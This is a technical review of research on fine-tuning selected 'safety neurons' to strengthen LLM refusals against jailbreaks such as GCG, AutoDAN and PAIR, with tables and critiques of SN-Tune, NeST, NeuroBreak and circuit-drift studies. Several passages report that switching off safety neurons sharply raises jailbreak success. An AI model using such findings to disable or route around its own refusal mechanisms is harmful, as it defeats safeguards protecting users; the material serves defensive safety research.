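The harmful score measures safety as the average attack success over four tests. One uses plain harmful requests, and the other three use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GCG adds an optimised suffix, AutoDAN evolves a disguised prompt, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. In the table, ability is the mean score on MMLU, ARC Challenge and GSM8K.

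| Model | Harmful score before | After circuit breakers | After SN-Tune | Ability before | Ability after SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 98.8 | 90.5 | 5.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 100 | 92.5 | 13.5 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
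| Mistral-7B (base) | 100 | 87.5 | 13.8 | 64.5 | 65.4 |

Circuit breakers, an earlier method, train added LoRA matrices to disrupt the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful output. They worked on the chat models but hardly changed the base models, which have had no safety training. SN-Tune was also faster, taking about 2 minutes for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 21 to 35 minutes for circuit breakers.

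Most of the gain in ability for Llama-3-8B-Instruct may come from a misprint. The gain is mostly due to GSM8K, where the score rises from 63.2 to 69.6, but the published average of 68.4 fits a GSM8K score of 63.0. If 63.0 is correct, ability rose by about one point after training, as in most of the other models.

The results for base models are surprising because a base model has few refusals to strengthen, so SN-Tune must be creating the behaviour with very little training. An optimiser such as AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so 50 updates would change a weight by at most about 0.00005, which is 0.25% of a weight of 0.02.

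Longer training reduced the Llama-2 base model's harmful score to zero after ten epochs, but its ability score also fell to zero. After three epochs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, ability was 6.8, compared with 29.8 before training. Changing only the safety neurons can therefore severely damage the model's other abilities. One possible reason is that the training data contain refusals and no ordinary answers, and a model that refused every request would score zero on both measures. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether SN-Tune makes models refuse harmless requests.

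The SN-Tune paper did not try training random neurons, so its results can't show whether SN-Tune needs the safety neurons in particular. It did include a random control when switching neurons off in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Switching off the safety neurons raised average attack success from 4% to 87%, while switching off an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 6%.

### Shared updates for groups of neurons

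Behrouzi and colleagues developed NeST, which trains even fewer numbers. After selecting feed-forward neurons with a probe, they record how strongly each one responds to every prompt in a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests. Within each layer, a clustering algorithm then groups neurons that respond to the same prompts. All neurons in a group receive the same update:

new incoming weights of neuron i = w_i + u_c(i)

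Here *w_i* contains the neuron's original weights, which stay frozen, and *u_c(i)* is a trainable list of numbers shared by its group. Suppose a layer has 100 selected neurons with 4,096 incoming weights each. Training them in two groups involves 8,192 numbers, compared with 409,600 if each neuron were trained separately. When training ends, NeST adds the updates to the original weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

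The training set has 20,000 examples, half of them plainly harmful requests with refusals and half reasoning questions with helpful answers. It contains no jailbreaks, so the tests measure whether refusal extends to disguised requests. This table shows average attack success over ten text models with about 1 to 15 billion parameters. The first two tests use Qwen3Guard as the judge, and the third repeats the first with Llama Guard.

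| Method | Numbers trained | WildJailbreak | JailBreakV-28k | WildJailbreak, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| SN-Tune | About 115 million | 50.4% | 33.2% | 11.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |

NeST was nearly as effective as full fine-tuning on both sets of jailbreaks. Its advantage over LoRA was 6.5 percentage points with Qwen3Guard as the judge, but only half a point with Llama Guard.

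The method also worked on four models that accept images. On the largest, Gemma 3 27B, attack success fell from 57% to 0.2% for text requests and from 84% to zero for requests inside images. Average attack success over all the image-model tests fell from 55.3% to 1.1%.

General ability fell somewhat, with average accuracy dropping from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The losses of about five points on ARC and four on MMLU are a noticeable alignment tax, though Behrouzi and colleagues call the changes minor.

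The tuned models refused 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts. This test was easy because the prompts came from Natural Reasoning, the collection that also supplied the harmless half of the training data. A harder test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous.

NeST can also restore safety after someone has fine-tuned a model for another purpose. Behrouzi and colleagues tested this on ten specialised versions of their text models, including one for medical consultation and one for financial reasoning. They trained new updates but reused the neurons and groups they had found in the original models. The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. They did not report how well the repaired models performed their specialised tasks.

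In these tests, SN-Tune made seven of the ten models less safe on WildJailbreak, although it improved safety on average on JailBreakV-28k. The retest doesn't refute the original results, because it used different models and jailbreaks. It may also have selected neurons differently. In Phi-4-mini, SN-Tune trained 599 million of the model's 3.8 billion weights, or 16%, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe safety neurons as less than 1% of a model.

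*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of SN-Tune to a model with 70 billion parameters. It selects neurons that rank in the top 1% for safety but outside the top 1% for utility, then trains them on successful jailbreaks paired with refusals. A round of training took 60 to 62 seconds on the 70B model and 40 to 55 seconds on an 8B one. Selective training is therefore practical at this size, but the timings don't measure how much safer the larger model became.

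Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful in choosing which safety neurons to strengthen. They labelled neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by whether their output pointed towards harmful or harmless content. When a security researcher using their system switched off the neurons that seemed to suppress harm, the share of jailbreaks the model resisted fell from 60% to 20%. Switching off the neurons that seemed to promote harm also lowered the share, to 50%, although it should have made the model safer. Some neurons in this second group appeared to support refusal indirectly, through later layers.

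### Safety neurons compared with random ones

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* includes a control that the other studies lack. It covers three models that accept images and text, with 8 to 11 billion parameters, and harmful requests in ten languages. The method has three steps:

1. In each feed-forward layer, take the top 3% of neurons on harmful inputs and remove any that are also in the top 3% on harmless ones.
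2. Add LoRA matrices *B* and *A*, which change the layer's weights by the product *BA*.
3. Train *B* only in the rows that belong to the selected neurons. Each row of *B* determines the change to one neuron, so the other neurons keep their original weights.

The experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B also trained an equal proportion of random neurons from the same layers. In the table, attack success is averaged over ten languages, for attacks with the danger mainly in the image or mainly in the text. MM-Vet tests general skill with images, and MGSM tests maths in several languages.

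| Model | What was trained | Share of weights | Attack success, image | Attack success, text | MM-Vet | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Nothing | – | 30.7% | 19.6% | 66.6 | 67.7 |
| | Ordinary LoRA | 0.11% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| | Random neurons | 0.03% | 7.7% | 7.3% | – | – |
| | Safety neurons | 0.03% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Nothing | – | 23.6% | 16.2% | 55.2 | 67.7 |
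| | Ordinary LoRA | 0.11% | 5.6% | 8.6% | 46.8 | 67.1 |
| | Safety neurons | 0.03% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Nothing | – | 20.9% | 22.3% | 47.1 | 59.5 |
| | Ordinary LoRA | 0.11% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 30.0 | 48.0 |
| | Safety neurons | 0.03% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 51.0 | 63.1 |

Training random neurons produced 94% of the improvement on image requests and 87% on text requests. Choosing the safety neurons therefore brought only a small extra benefit, which does not support the paper's description of them as "irreplaceable" targets.

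Even that benefit is uncertain. The test set has 5,080 requests, about half of each kind, so the differences are about 37 answers for images and 48 for text. If all the answers are independent, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors for images and 2.7 for text. The paper lists a single random seed for training and gives one result for random neurons. Another random group, or another run with the same group, might have closed or widened the gap.

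The same neurons differed far more from random ones when the researchers switched them off. Attack success then rose from 31% to 51% for image requests and from 20% to 58% for text requests. With random neurons switched off instead, it was 26% for images and 21% for text. So the unedited model depends on these neurons to refuse, but training other neurons can add refusal almost as well. Wang and Veitch found something similar when they trained edits at random attention heads.

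The case for selective training may be stronger for general ability. Ordinary LoRA lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score by 17 points, whereas training only the safety neurons raised it by 4. But neither method harmed Qwen's general ability. The study gives no general-ability scores for training randomly chosen neurons, so the better results in LLaVA could come from choosing the right neurons or simply from changing fewer weights.

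Over-refusal was low after training. Qwen refused 2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a collection written to catch unnecessary refusals, up from none. Refusals on MM-Vet rose from 6.8% to 7.3%. This check is more demanding than the one for NeST, but it again includes no comparison with random neurons.

### Putting new behaviour into redundant units

The idea of reusing idle parts of a network comes from research on teaching one network several tasks. In *PackNet* (2018), Mallya and Lazebnik trained an image network on one task, set a large share of the smallest weights in each layer to zero, and briefly retrained the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy. They then froze the remaining weights and trained the zeroed ones on a second task. By repeating this, they added three tasks to a network that already recognised everyday objects, with accuracy close to that of a separate network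 for each task.

PackNet protects the old task completely because it records which weights belong to each task. When the network runs the first task, PackNet switches off all the weights added later. A chat model can't do this in the same way because it must be able to refuse during any task, so the weights trained for new behaviour stay active on every request.

Li and Kim applied a similar idea to language models, calling the redundant units an "alignment budget". They used the original Llama-7B, a base model with no official chat version. They identified the least important 20% of units using their variance score, computed on Alpaca without its safety-related examples. They then trained only these units on Alpaca and compared the result with training the whole model. MT-Bench scores conversations on a scale from 1 to 10.

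| Test | Before training | All weights trained | Only redundant units trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.2% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| MMLU | 32.2% | 37.8% | 33.7% |
| Average of six other benchmarks | 70.0% | 72.3% | 71.8% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 1.32 | 2.83 | 3.50 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 1.02 | 1.47 | 1.50 |

The redundant units evidently learned to follow instructions. Li and Kim conclude that training only these units avoided the alignment tax, pointing to GSM8K in particular. But full training lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 points, which is about six of the test's 1,319 problems and well within chance, and it improved scores on the other seven benchmarks. Because full training did so little harm, the experiment can't show that training only the redundant units prevents it.

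The higher GSM8K score is a real difference of about 60 test problems, but its cause is unclear because Li and Kim trained the redundant units for twice as many epochs to reach the same or lower training loss. On MMLU, training only these units produced about a quarter of the gain from full training. Li and Kim did not train a random 20% of units for comparison, so neither result can be attributed to redundancy.

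They also tested instruction following rather than safety, and the result may not carry over. They expected it to because safety training is one part of alignment, but learning to answer in a helpful format affects nearly every reply, whereas a model has to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

Redundant units may be poorly placed to learn such a distinction. A neuron contributes its activation *a* times its outgoing weights *w*. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then

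gradient for w = a · g

gradient for a = w · g

If both *a* and *w* are small, both gradients are small, so learning is slow unless the optimiser rescales them. A neuron can also have a low variance score because its activation is large but nearly constant. Its outgoing weights then change quickly, but this shifts the output by almost the same amount on every request. For the neuron to help with refusal, fine-tuning must first change its incoming weights so that it responds differently to harmful and harmless requests.

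Not all of these units were idle, since An and colleagues found that pruning 20% of the same model by this kind of score made it worse at predicting text. Overwriting them could therefore do some damage, unlike in PackNet, where retraining compensates for the deleted weights before anything new takes their place.

### Why a small random group can be enough

Fine-tuning a random part of a model also works well outside safety research. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) froze most of a language model's weights and trained a random selection. This matched LoRA's performance on various language tasks with fewer trainable weights, provided the learning rate was larger than usual.

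A result from the vision-language study helps to explain this, although the paper uses it to support training the safety neurons. Let *g_s* be the gradient of the safety loss and *P* a mask that keeps only the chosen weights. One training step is

θ_new = θ − η P g_s

where *θ* contains the weights and *η* is the step size. Let *κ* be the share of the safety gradient's length that remains after masking:

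κ = ‖P g_s‖ / ‖g_s‖

If the step is small enough, then

reduction in safety loss ≥ ½ η κ² ‖g_s‖²

The proof works for any mask, so a random one also reduces the loss unless it removes the gradient entirely. If a random mask keeps a fraction *p* of the weights, the expected value of *κ*² is *p*. A mask that keeps 1% of the weights therefore has a *κ* of about 0.1. The guaranteed progress per step is only 1% of what it would be without a mask, but larger or more steps can make up for this. That fits the larger learning rates Xu and Zhang needed.

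The labels matter more for side effects. If *g_u* is the gradient of the utility loss, the same analysis gives

change in utility loss ≤ η ρ ‖g_u‖ ‖P g_s‖ + a term in η²

Here *ρ* measures how closely the masked update lines up with the utility gradient, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). Good labels should give a large *κ* and a small *ρ*. The study assumes values for both instead of measuring them, so it doesn't show that safety neurons have this advantage over random ones.

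Changing different weights can produce the same refusal with different side effects. Suppose three units feed into the model's refusal score, and training has to raise that score by 1 on a harmful request by changing a single outgoing weight.

| Unit trained | Activation on harmful request | Activation on ordinary request | Weight change needed | Rise in refusal score on ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
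| Safety | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

All three changes work equally well on the harmful request, but only the first leaves the ordinary request nearly unaffected, and the redundant unit needs the largest change. Measuring attack success alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the labels matter. In a real network, training can also alter the incoming weights and combine many units, which makes poor choices of unit easier to correct.

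Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that which weights change in training isn't arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined ten models and seven training methods, including DPO. Every weight was free to change, but only 5% to 30% did. Training just those weights from the start gave nearly the same model. The sets of weights that changed under different random seeds and data also overlapped more than chance would predict.

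However, these weights were spread across almost every matrix, and the researchers could identify them only after a full training run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also attribute part of the apparent concentration to the 16-bit format used to store weights, because rounding hides very small updates to other weights. The finding therefore doesn't show that safety labels assigned before training identify the weights that training would change.

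NeST's own results are also ambiguous. Behrouzi and colleagues varied the minimum probe coefficient for selecting a neuron. Average attack success was 3.7% with the strictest threshold, 1.1% with the default and 0.5% with the loosest, so adding neurons with weaker links to harmfulness helped. Those neurons may still belong to the safety mechanism, or changing more weights may simply help. In another test, giving each neuron its own update instead of a shared one lowered attack success from 1.1% to 0.3%, but raised the number of trained values from 0.4 million to 5.3 million.

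In Yi and colleagues' repair method, however, copying values from a safer model into random entries helped much less than copying them into the selected ones. Copying sets fixed values at the chosen locations, whereas training can search for values that work in whichever locations it is allowed to change. Labels may therefore matter more for repairs that copy weights than for those that train them.

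### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether the labels matter, researchers could take one chat model and train each of these groups on the same safety data, freezing everything else:

- the highest-ranked safety units;
- the units ranked most redundant;
- random units from the whole model;
- random units with the same number in each layer as the safety group;
- random units with the same number in each layer as the redundant group.

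The groups should contain units of the same kind and size and have the same number of trainable values, with no sharing of updates. Sharing makes the number of weights changed larger than the number of values trained. In NeST, for example, 0.4 million shared values alter about 5.3 million weights.

Researchers should choose the best learning rate for each group separately, since random groups may need a larger one. They should then compare the models once they reach the same loss on held-out refusals and ordinary answers, and record how many updates each group needed. They should also report any group that never reaches that loss. The tests should include unfamiliar jailbreaks, general benchmarks and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

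If only the number of trained values matters, all five groups should give similar results. If the safety labels matter, tuning the safety group should take fewer updates, produce a model that resists more jailbreaks at the same loss, or do less damage to general ability than tuning random units from the same layers. If redundant units are a useful budget, tuning them should preserve more general ability than tuning their own random controls. Tuning different groups could also produce equally safe models with different side effects, as in the example with three units.

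Each group needs several training runs, with a new random group drawn each time. A standard rule of thumb for the number of runs per group is

n ≈ 16 σ² / δ²

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the difference the experiment should be able to detect. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The advantage of safety neurons over random ones on image requests was about 1.5 percentage points. If attack success varied by one point between runs, detecting a difference that small would take about seven runs per group. If it varied by two points, it would take 28.

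## How units change role during fine-tuning

Researchers who freeze or train selected units usually score them once, before fine-tuning, and use those scores until training ends. But the scores can become outdated as training changes the network. A unit that mattered for refusal at the start may matter less later, even if its own weights stay frozen, because its inputs can change.

### Li and Kim's counts for Llama-2

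Li and Kim labelled the units of Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions from Dolly, and labelled the units again. In the table, rows show the units' groups before fine-tuning, columns show their groups afterwards, and each entry is a share of all units.

| Label before | Safety after | Utility after | Shared after | Redundant after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
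| Safety | 0.44% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% | 1.30% |
| Utility | 0.00% | 12.14% | 1.12% | 0.01% | 13.27% |
| Shared | 0.00% | 1.32% | 69.19% | 0.05% | 70.57% |
| Redundant | 0.00% | 0.05% | 7.44% | 7.38% | 14.86% |
| Total after | 0.45% | 13.51% | 78.60% | 7.44% | 100% |

About 89% of units kept their label, but only a third of the safety units did. Li and Kim conclude that the model becomes better at the new task by converting units that used to serve safety. The counts support this only weakly. Almost no safety units became utility units. Some shared units became utility units (1.32%), but nearly as many utility units became shared (1.12%). The largest change, from redundant to shared, was almost nine times as large as the loss of safety units. Since "shared" is also the label for unsorted units, a safety unit that becomes shared hasn't necessarily gained a new function.

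The experiment also lacks a baseline. Some units would have switched groups even if Li and Kim had relabelled the unchanged model with new calibration data. Other scoring methods select noticeably different units when the prompts change, so part of the "transfer" may be noise. To measure this noise, researchers could label the original model twice, with different prompts, and subtract the number of units that switch groups from the number that switch after tuning.

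Noise probably explains why units moved between the utility and shared groups better than it explains why units left the safety group. Noise should move units in both directions, but 0.85% of units left the safety group and almost none joined it. This could happen if the ranking stayed much the same and the cut-off moved. Li and Kim say they re-evaluated the scores, but not how they set the cut-offs the second time. If they kept a fixed threshold, tuning must have lowered many safety scores. If they chose new group sizes, the safety group shrank partly because of that choice. Either way, nearly every unit labelled as safety after tuning already had that label before, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to freeze those units.

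Feed-forward neurons make up 99.7% of the units, so the totals in the table barely reflect changes in the attention heads. Li and Kim's separate percentages for attention match whole numbers out of 1,024, the number of attention heads in the model. If these percentages are counts of heads, the model had four safety heads, of which three became shared and one became a utility head.

Li and Kim made a similar comparison between the base model, Llama-2-7B, and the chat model. They labelled the base model's units only as utility (85.1%) or redundant (14.9%), because it had no safety training. Every unit labelled safety or shared in the chat model therefore had to change label, even if its behaviour stayed the same. These label changes make up most of the reported transfer, since about two thirds of all units went from utility to shared.

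Around 90% of the chat model's safety units had been utility units in the base model, close to the 85% expected if safety training had picked units at random. Of the two published charts of this comparison, one shows that 81% of the redundant units stayed redundant, and the other shows 60%. Li and Kim's statement that these units remain "largely unused" fits the 81% figure better.

### Tracking circuits during training

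Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed such changes step by step. (They are not the team that patched safety neurons.) Their units are whole weight matrices, such as one of the four matrices in an attention head. They treat the model as a graph in which the matrices are nodes and the signals between them are edges. The importance *I* of an edge is the change in the model's output when they replace its signal with one from a different input. They use three measures:

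- **Circuit distance** adds up the changes in importance over all edges: Σ |I_before − I_after|.
- **Circuit stability** is the rank correlation between the edge importances from two random fifths of the data, in the same model.
- **Circuit conflict** turns the circuits for two tasks into logical conditions about which parts must be active, and counts the conditions that clash.

They used 15 datasets, including arithmetic, film reviews and factual questions, with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In most experiments they trained the model on one target task while trying to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. None of the tasks involved refusing harmful requests.

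Circuits moved in every task, usually more in attention than in the feed-forward (MLP) layers. These are results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
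| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The team classes the first two tasks as skills and the last two as knowledge. It argues that skills depend more on attention, so the circuits for skills should change more. One exception was a task about matching pronouns to names, where the MLP parts moved slightly more than attention. Circuits also moved when the team trained on examples that the model already answered correctly. Increasing the training set for another task from 500 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the distance, so the movement isn't just due to a shortage of data.

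Circuit stability is close to the baseline that Li and Kim's experiment lacks, because it compares two measurements of the same model. Attention has the largest distances and the lowest stability, so some of its apparent movement may be measurement noise. The team could have checked this by calculating the distance between two samples in an unchanged model, but doesn't report doing so.

### Training the old circuit or a random one

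If circuits move during fine-tuning, a circuit found beforehand may be a poor guide to which parts to train. The team compared training everything, training only the 800 matrices in the original circuit, and training 800 random matrices with the same balance of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, training the original circuit gave better accuracy and less conflict than training everything, but had no substantial advantage over training random matrices. With between 500 and 4,000 trainable matrices, accuracy was 71% to 76% for the circuit and 72% to 75% for random matrices.

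The team argues that freezing everything outside the original circuit blocks parts of the model that would have become important later. To test this, they trained the model with nothing frozen, found its circuit afterwards, and then started again from the original model, training only the parts in that later circuit. Accuracy on arithmetic and OpenBookQA was better than with the original circuit. This supports the argument, but the method isn't practical because it requires completing the unrestricted training first.

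Other researchers have reported that choosing parts in this way works much better than choosing at random. The team attributes these successes to knowledge tasks, where circuits move less and old labels stay useful for longer. To test this, they made models unlearn either hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) or the ability to continue a repeated pattern:

| Unlearning task | Parts trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy |
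|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| | Original circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated patterns | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| | Original circuit | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Forgetting is the error rate on the material the model should forget. The circuit's advantage over random parts was larger for biology, as predicted, but was still only about two points on each measure. Two tasks can't establish a general difference between knowledge and skills. Learning facts about invented authors is clearly a knowledge task, yet Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing where a model had learned them. Slow-moving circuits may therefore help localisation, but they don't guarantee it will work.

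It is unclear which category refusal belongs to. All four of Li and Kim's safety heads lost that label during fine-tuning, compared with about two thirds of the safety neurons. This fits the idea that attention changes more, but four heads are too few to draw a conclusion.

### How curvature can bend updates towards safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning updates can start out orthogonal (at right angles) to the directions that safety depends on, but not stay orthogonal. If so, choosing updates that are orthogonal at the start may not protect safety, as is commonly hoped.

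They measure the sensitivity of safe behaviour with the Fisher information matrix *F*. It describes how much small changes in the weights alter the model's answer probabilities, here on safety data. If θ* contains the original weights and Δθ is the change, then

loss of safety ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

There is no term proportional to Δθ itself because Springer and colleagues assume that the original model is already optimal on the safety data. Let *P* keep only the part of a change that lies along the most sensitive directions, let *g* be the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and let *H* describe how that gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time *t* in very small steps,

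θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms in t³

Even if *g* has no component along the sensitive directions, *Hg* may have one. The result needs three conditions:

1. Nearly all the sensitivity lies in a few directions.
2. The initial gradient is almost orthogonal to them: ‖P g‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature pushes training towards them: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, with γ above zero.

Springer and colleagues then prove that

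‖F^½ P (θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½ γ t² − ε t − terms in t³

When ε is negligible, the loss of safety is about γ²t⁴/8, which is half the square of the right-hand side. Doubling the training time would multiply this loss of safety by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

An invented model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can start in a harmless direction and then move into a sensitive one. Let *x* be the harmless direction and *y* the sensitive one, with both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 0.2xy. At first, the gradient changes only *x*. As *x* grows, the gradient changes *y* too, and after time *t* the weights are roughly x = t and y = 0.1t². If safety falls by ½y², the drop is about 0.005 at t = 1 and 0.08 at t = 2.

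The fourth-power law, however, needs a further assumption about how the safe region bends. The approximation for the loss of safety leaves out terms that can grow as t³, and for small *t* these can be larger than t⁴. Suppose the safe value of *y* is 0.1x² instead of 0. The sensitive direction at the start is the same and all three conditions still hold, but training now follows the safe region and does almost no damage.

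This also affects what the theory implies for freezing. Springer and colleagues argue that methods which avoid the original sensitive directions will eventually fail, but their inequality describes training without such a constraint. In the two-weight example, one can block every change in *y*:

| Safe region | Damage at t = 2, ordinary training | Damage at t = 2, *y* blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Straight (y = 0) | 0.08 | 0 |
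| Curved (y = 0.1x²) | Almost 0 | 0.08 |

Blocking the original sensitive direction works completely if the safe region is straight but does harm if it curves. Curvature in the fine-tuning loss makes old labels useless only if the directions that matter for safety also change.

There is some evidence that units change role during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the model's safety behaviour less sensitive to weight changes, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrated the sensitivity in late MLP modules. A map of this sensitivity made before the harmless fine-tuning would not show that shift.

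Springer and colleagues' experiments test only part of their theory. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and confirmed that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. They also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the more harmful datasets from the less harmful ones. This measure failed for a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data, which raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between overlap and harmfulness.

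γ was not measured because it was too expensive to compute, so it is unknown whether curvature causes the damage in real models. The damage is also not inevitable in practice. After LoRA training on maths problems or dialogue summaries, Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10, essentially the same as before.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) explain the loss of safety by tracking the probability that an answer is aligned, without giving units any roles. They divide the change in this probability into a driving force from the training data and a rebound force from the model's existing answers. The rebound is stronger when those answers are less varied, so a model that has learned a narrow set of refusals should lose them more easily. They also predict that a model will relearn alignment faster than it first learned it, and they confirmed this in several settings.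 This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a few refusals can repair a damaged model.

### Relabelling, gradient scores and projection

To keep the labels current, a developer could pause training every few hundred steps, score the units again and update the frozen group. Li and Kim rescored units during training to measure transfer, but did not use the new scores to change which units they froze. A useful experiment would compare a frozen group that stays the same throughout training with a regularly updated one of the same size. One risk of relabelling is that, once refusal has weakened, the new scores may describe the damaged mechanism. It would be safer to keep the original refusals as calibration data and stop training if the model no longer gives them a high probability.

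A second response is to **score units by gradients**, on the grounds that gradients indicate where training is about to make changes. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of finding circuits in *Navigating by Old Maps*. EAP estimates the importance of edges from gradients, ACDC removes edges one at a time, and EdgePruning learns which edges to keep. They then trained only the selected parts:

| Task | Method | Circuit distance (10⁻⁵) | Target accuracy | OpenBookQA accuracy |
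|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | EAP | 1.27 | 73% | 26% |
| | ACDC | 1.42 | 71% | 22% |
| | EdgePruning | 1.55 | 74% | 25% |
| Pronouns | EAP | 3.27 | 91% | 28% |
| | ACDC | 4.66 | 88% | 25% |
| | EdgePruning | 3.69 | 84% | 30% |

Circuits changed least with EAP, and two other gradient-based methods also produced small changes on arithmetic. The team infers that gradient-based methods better predict the roles units will have later. This evidence is indirect, because a circuit can change less without being the one that unrestricted training would have produced. Comparing EAP's selection with that later circuit would test the inference more directly. The gain in accuracy was also inconsistent, as EdgePruning was slightly more accurate on arithmetic.

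The third response is to **project each update**, which changes the direction of training instead of freezing units. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use projection to protect general ability during safety training, the reverse of protecting refusal during ordinary fine-tuning. Every few steps, their method computes gradients on small sets of ordinary examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It turns these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of *U*, and removes them from the safety gradient:

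g_new = g_safe − U Uᵀ g_safe

A small step along g_new leaves the losses on the ordinary examples unchanged to a first approximation. Among all directions with this property, g_new reduces the safety loss fastest.

They tested it on two chat models, training each first on example answers and then with DPO. Higher scores are better on all four tests. The first two measure safety, and IFEval measures instruction following.

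| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| | Ordinary | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| | Projected | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| | Ordinary | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| | Projected | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Projection preserved much more instruction following in both models, with some loss of safety in Llama. These scores are more informative than the paper's headline figure, the average gain over ten tests, which rose from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. That figure averages relative changes, and the original model scored only 1.9% on SimpleQA, so a three-point rise on that test accounts for more than the whole increase.

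Sun and colleagues also compared different intervals for recomputing the directions, which is the most direct evidence on whether old measurements remain useful. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B with DPO alone:

| Directions recomputed | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.49 | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
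| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.91 | 61.9 | 72.9 |
| Never | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 | 74.9 |

Directions computed only at the start gave no protection on SimpleQA, while recomputing them every five steps more than doubled the score. MMLU, however, was highest without recomputing. Gradient directions may also become outdated faster than unit labels, since a gradient can turn sharply while the ranking of important units stays similar. The extra computation is moderate. In a test that trained on example answers, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data.

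To protect refusal instead, a developer could swap the two roles and remove the refusal gradient from each ordinary update. This is difficult because, as with SNIP scores, the gradient of the refusal loss is close to zero in a well-aligned model. In the two-weight example with the straight safe region, that gradient is exactly zero at the start and points along *y* only after *y* has moved. A developer who recomputed it often would detect the damage early but not prevent it. The sensitive directions of *F* avoid this problem, though they too would need recomputing if the safe region curves.

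## Measuring side effects

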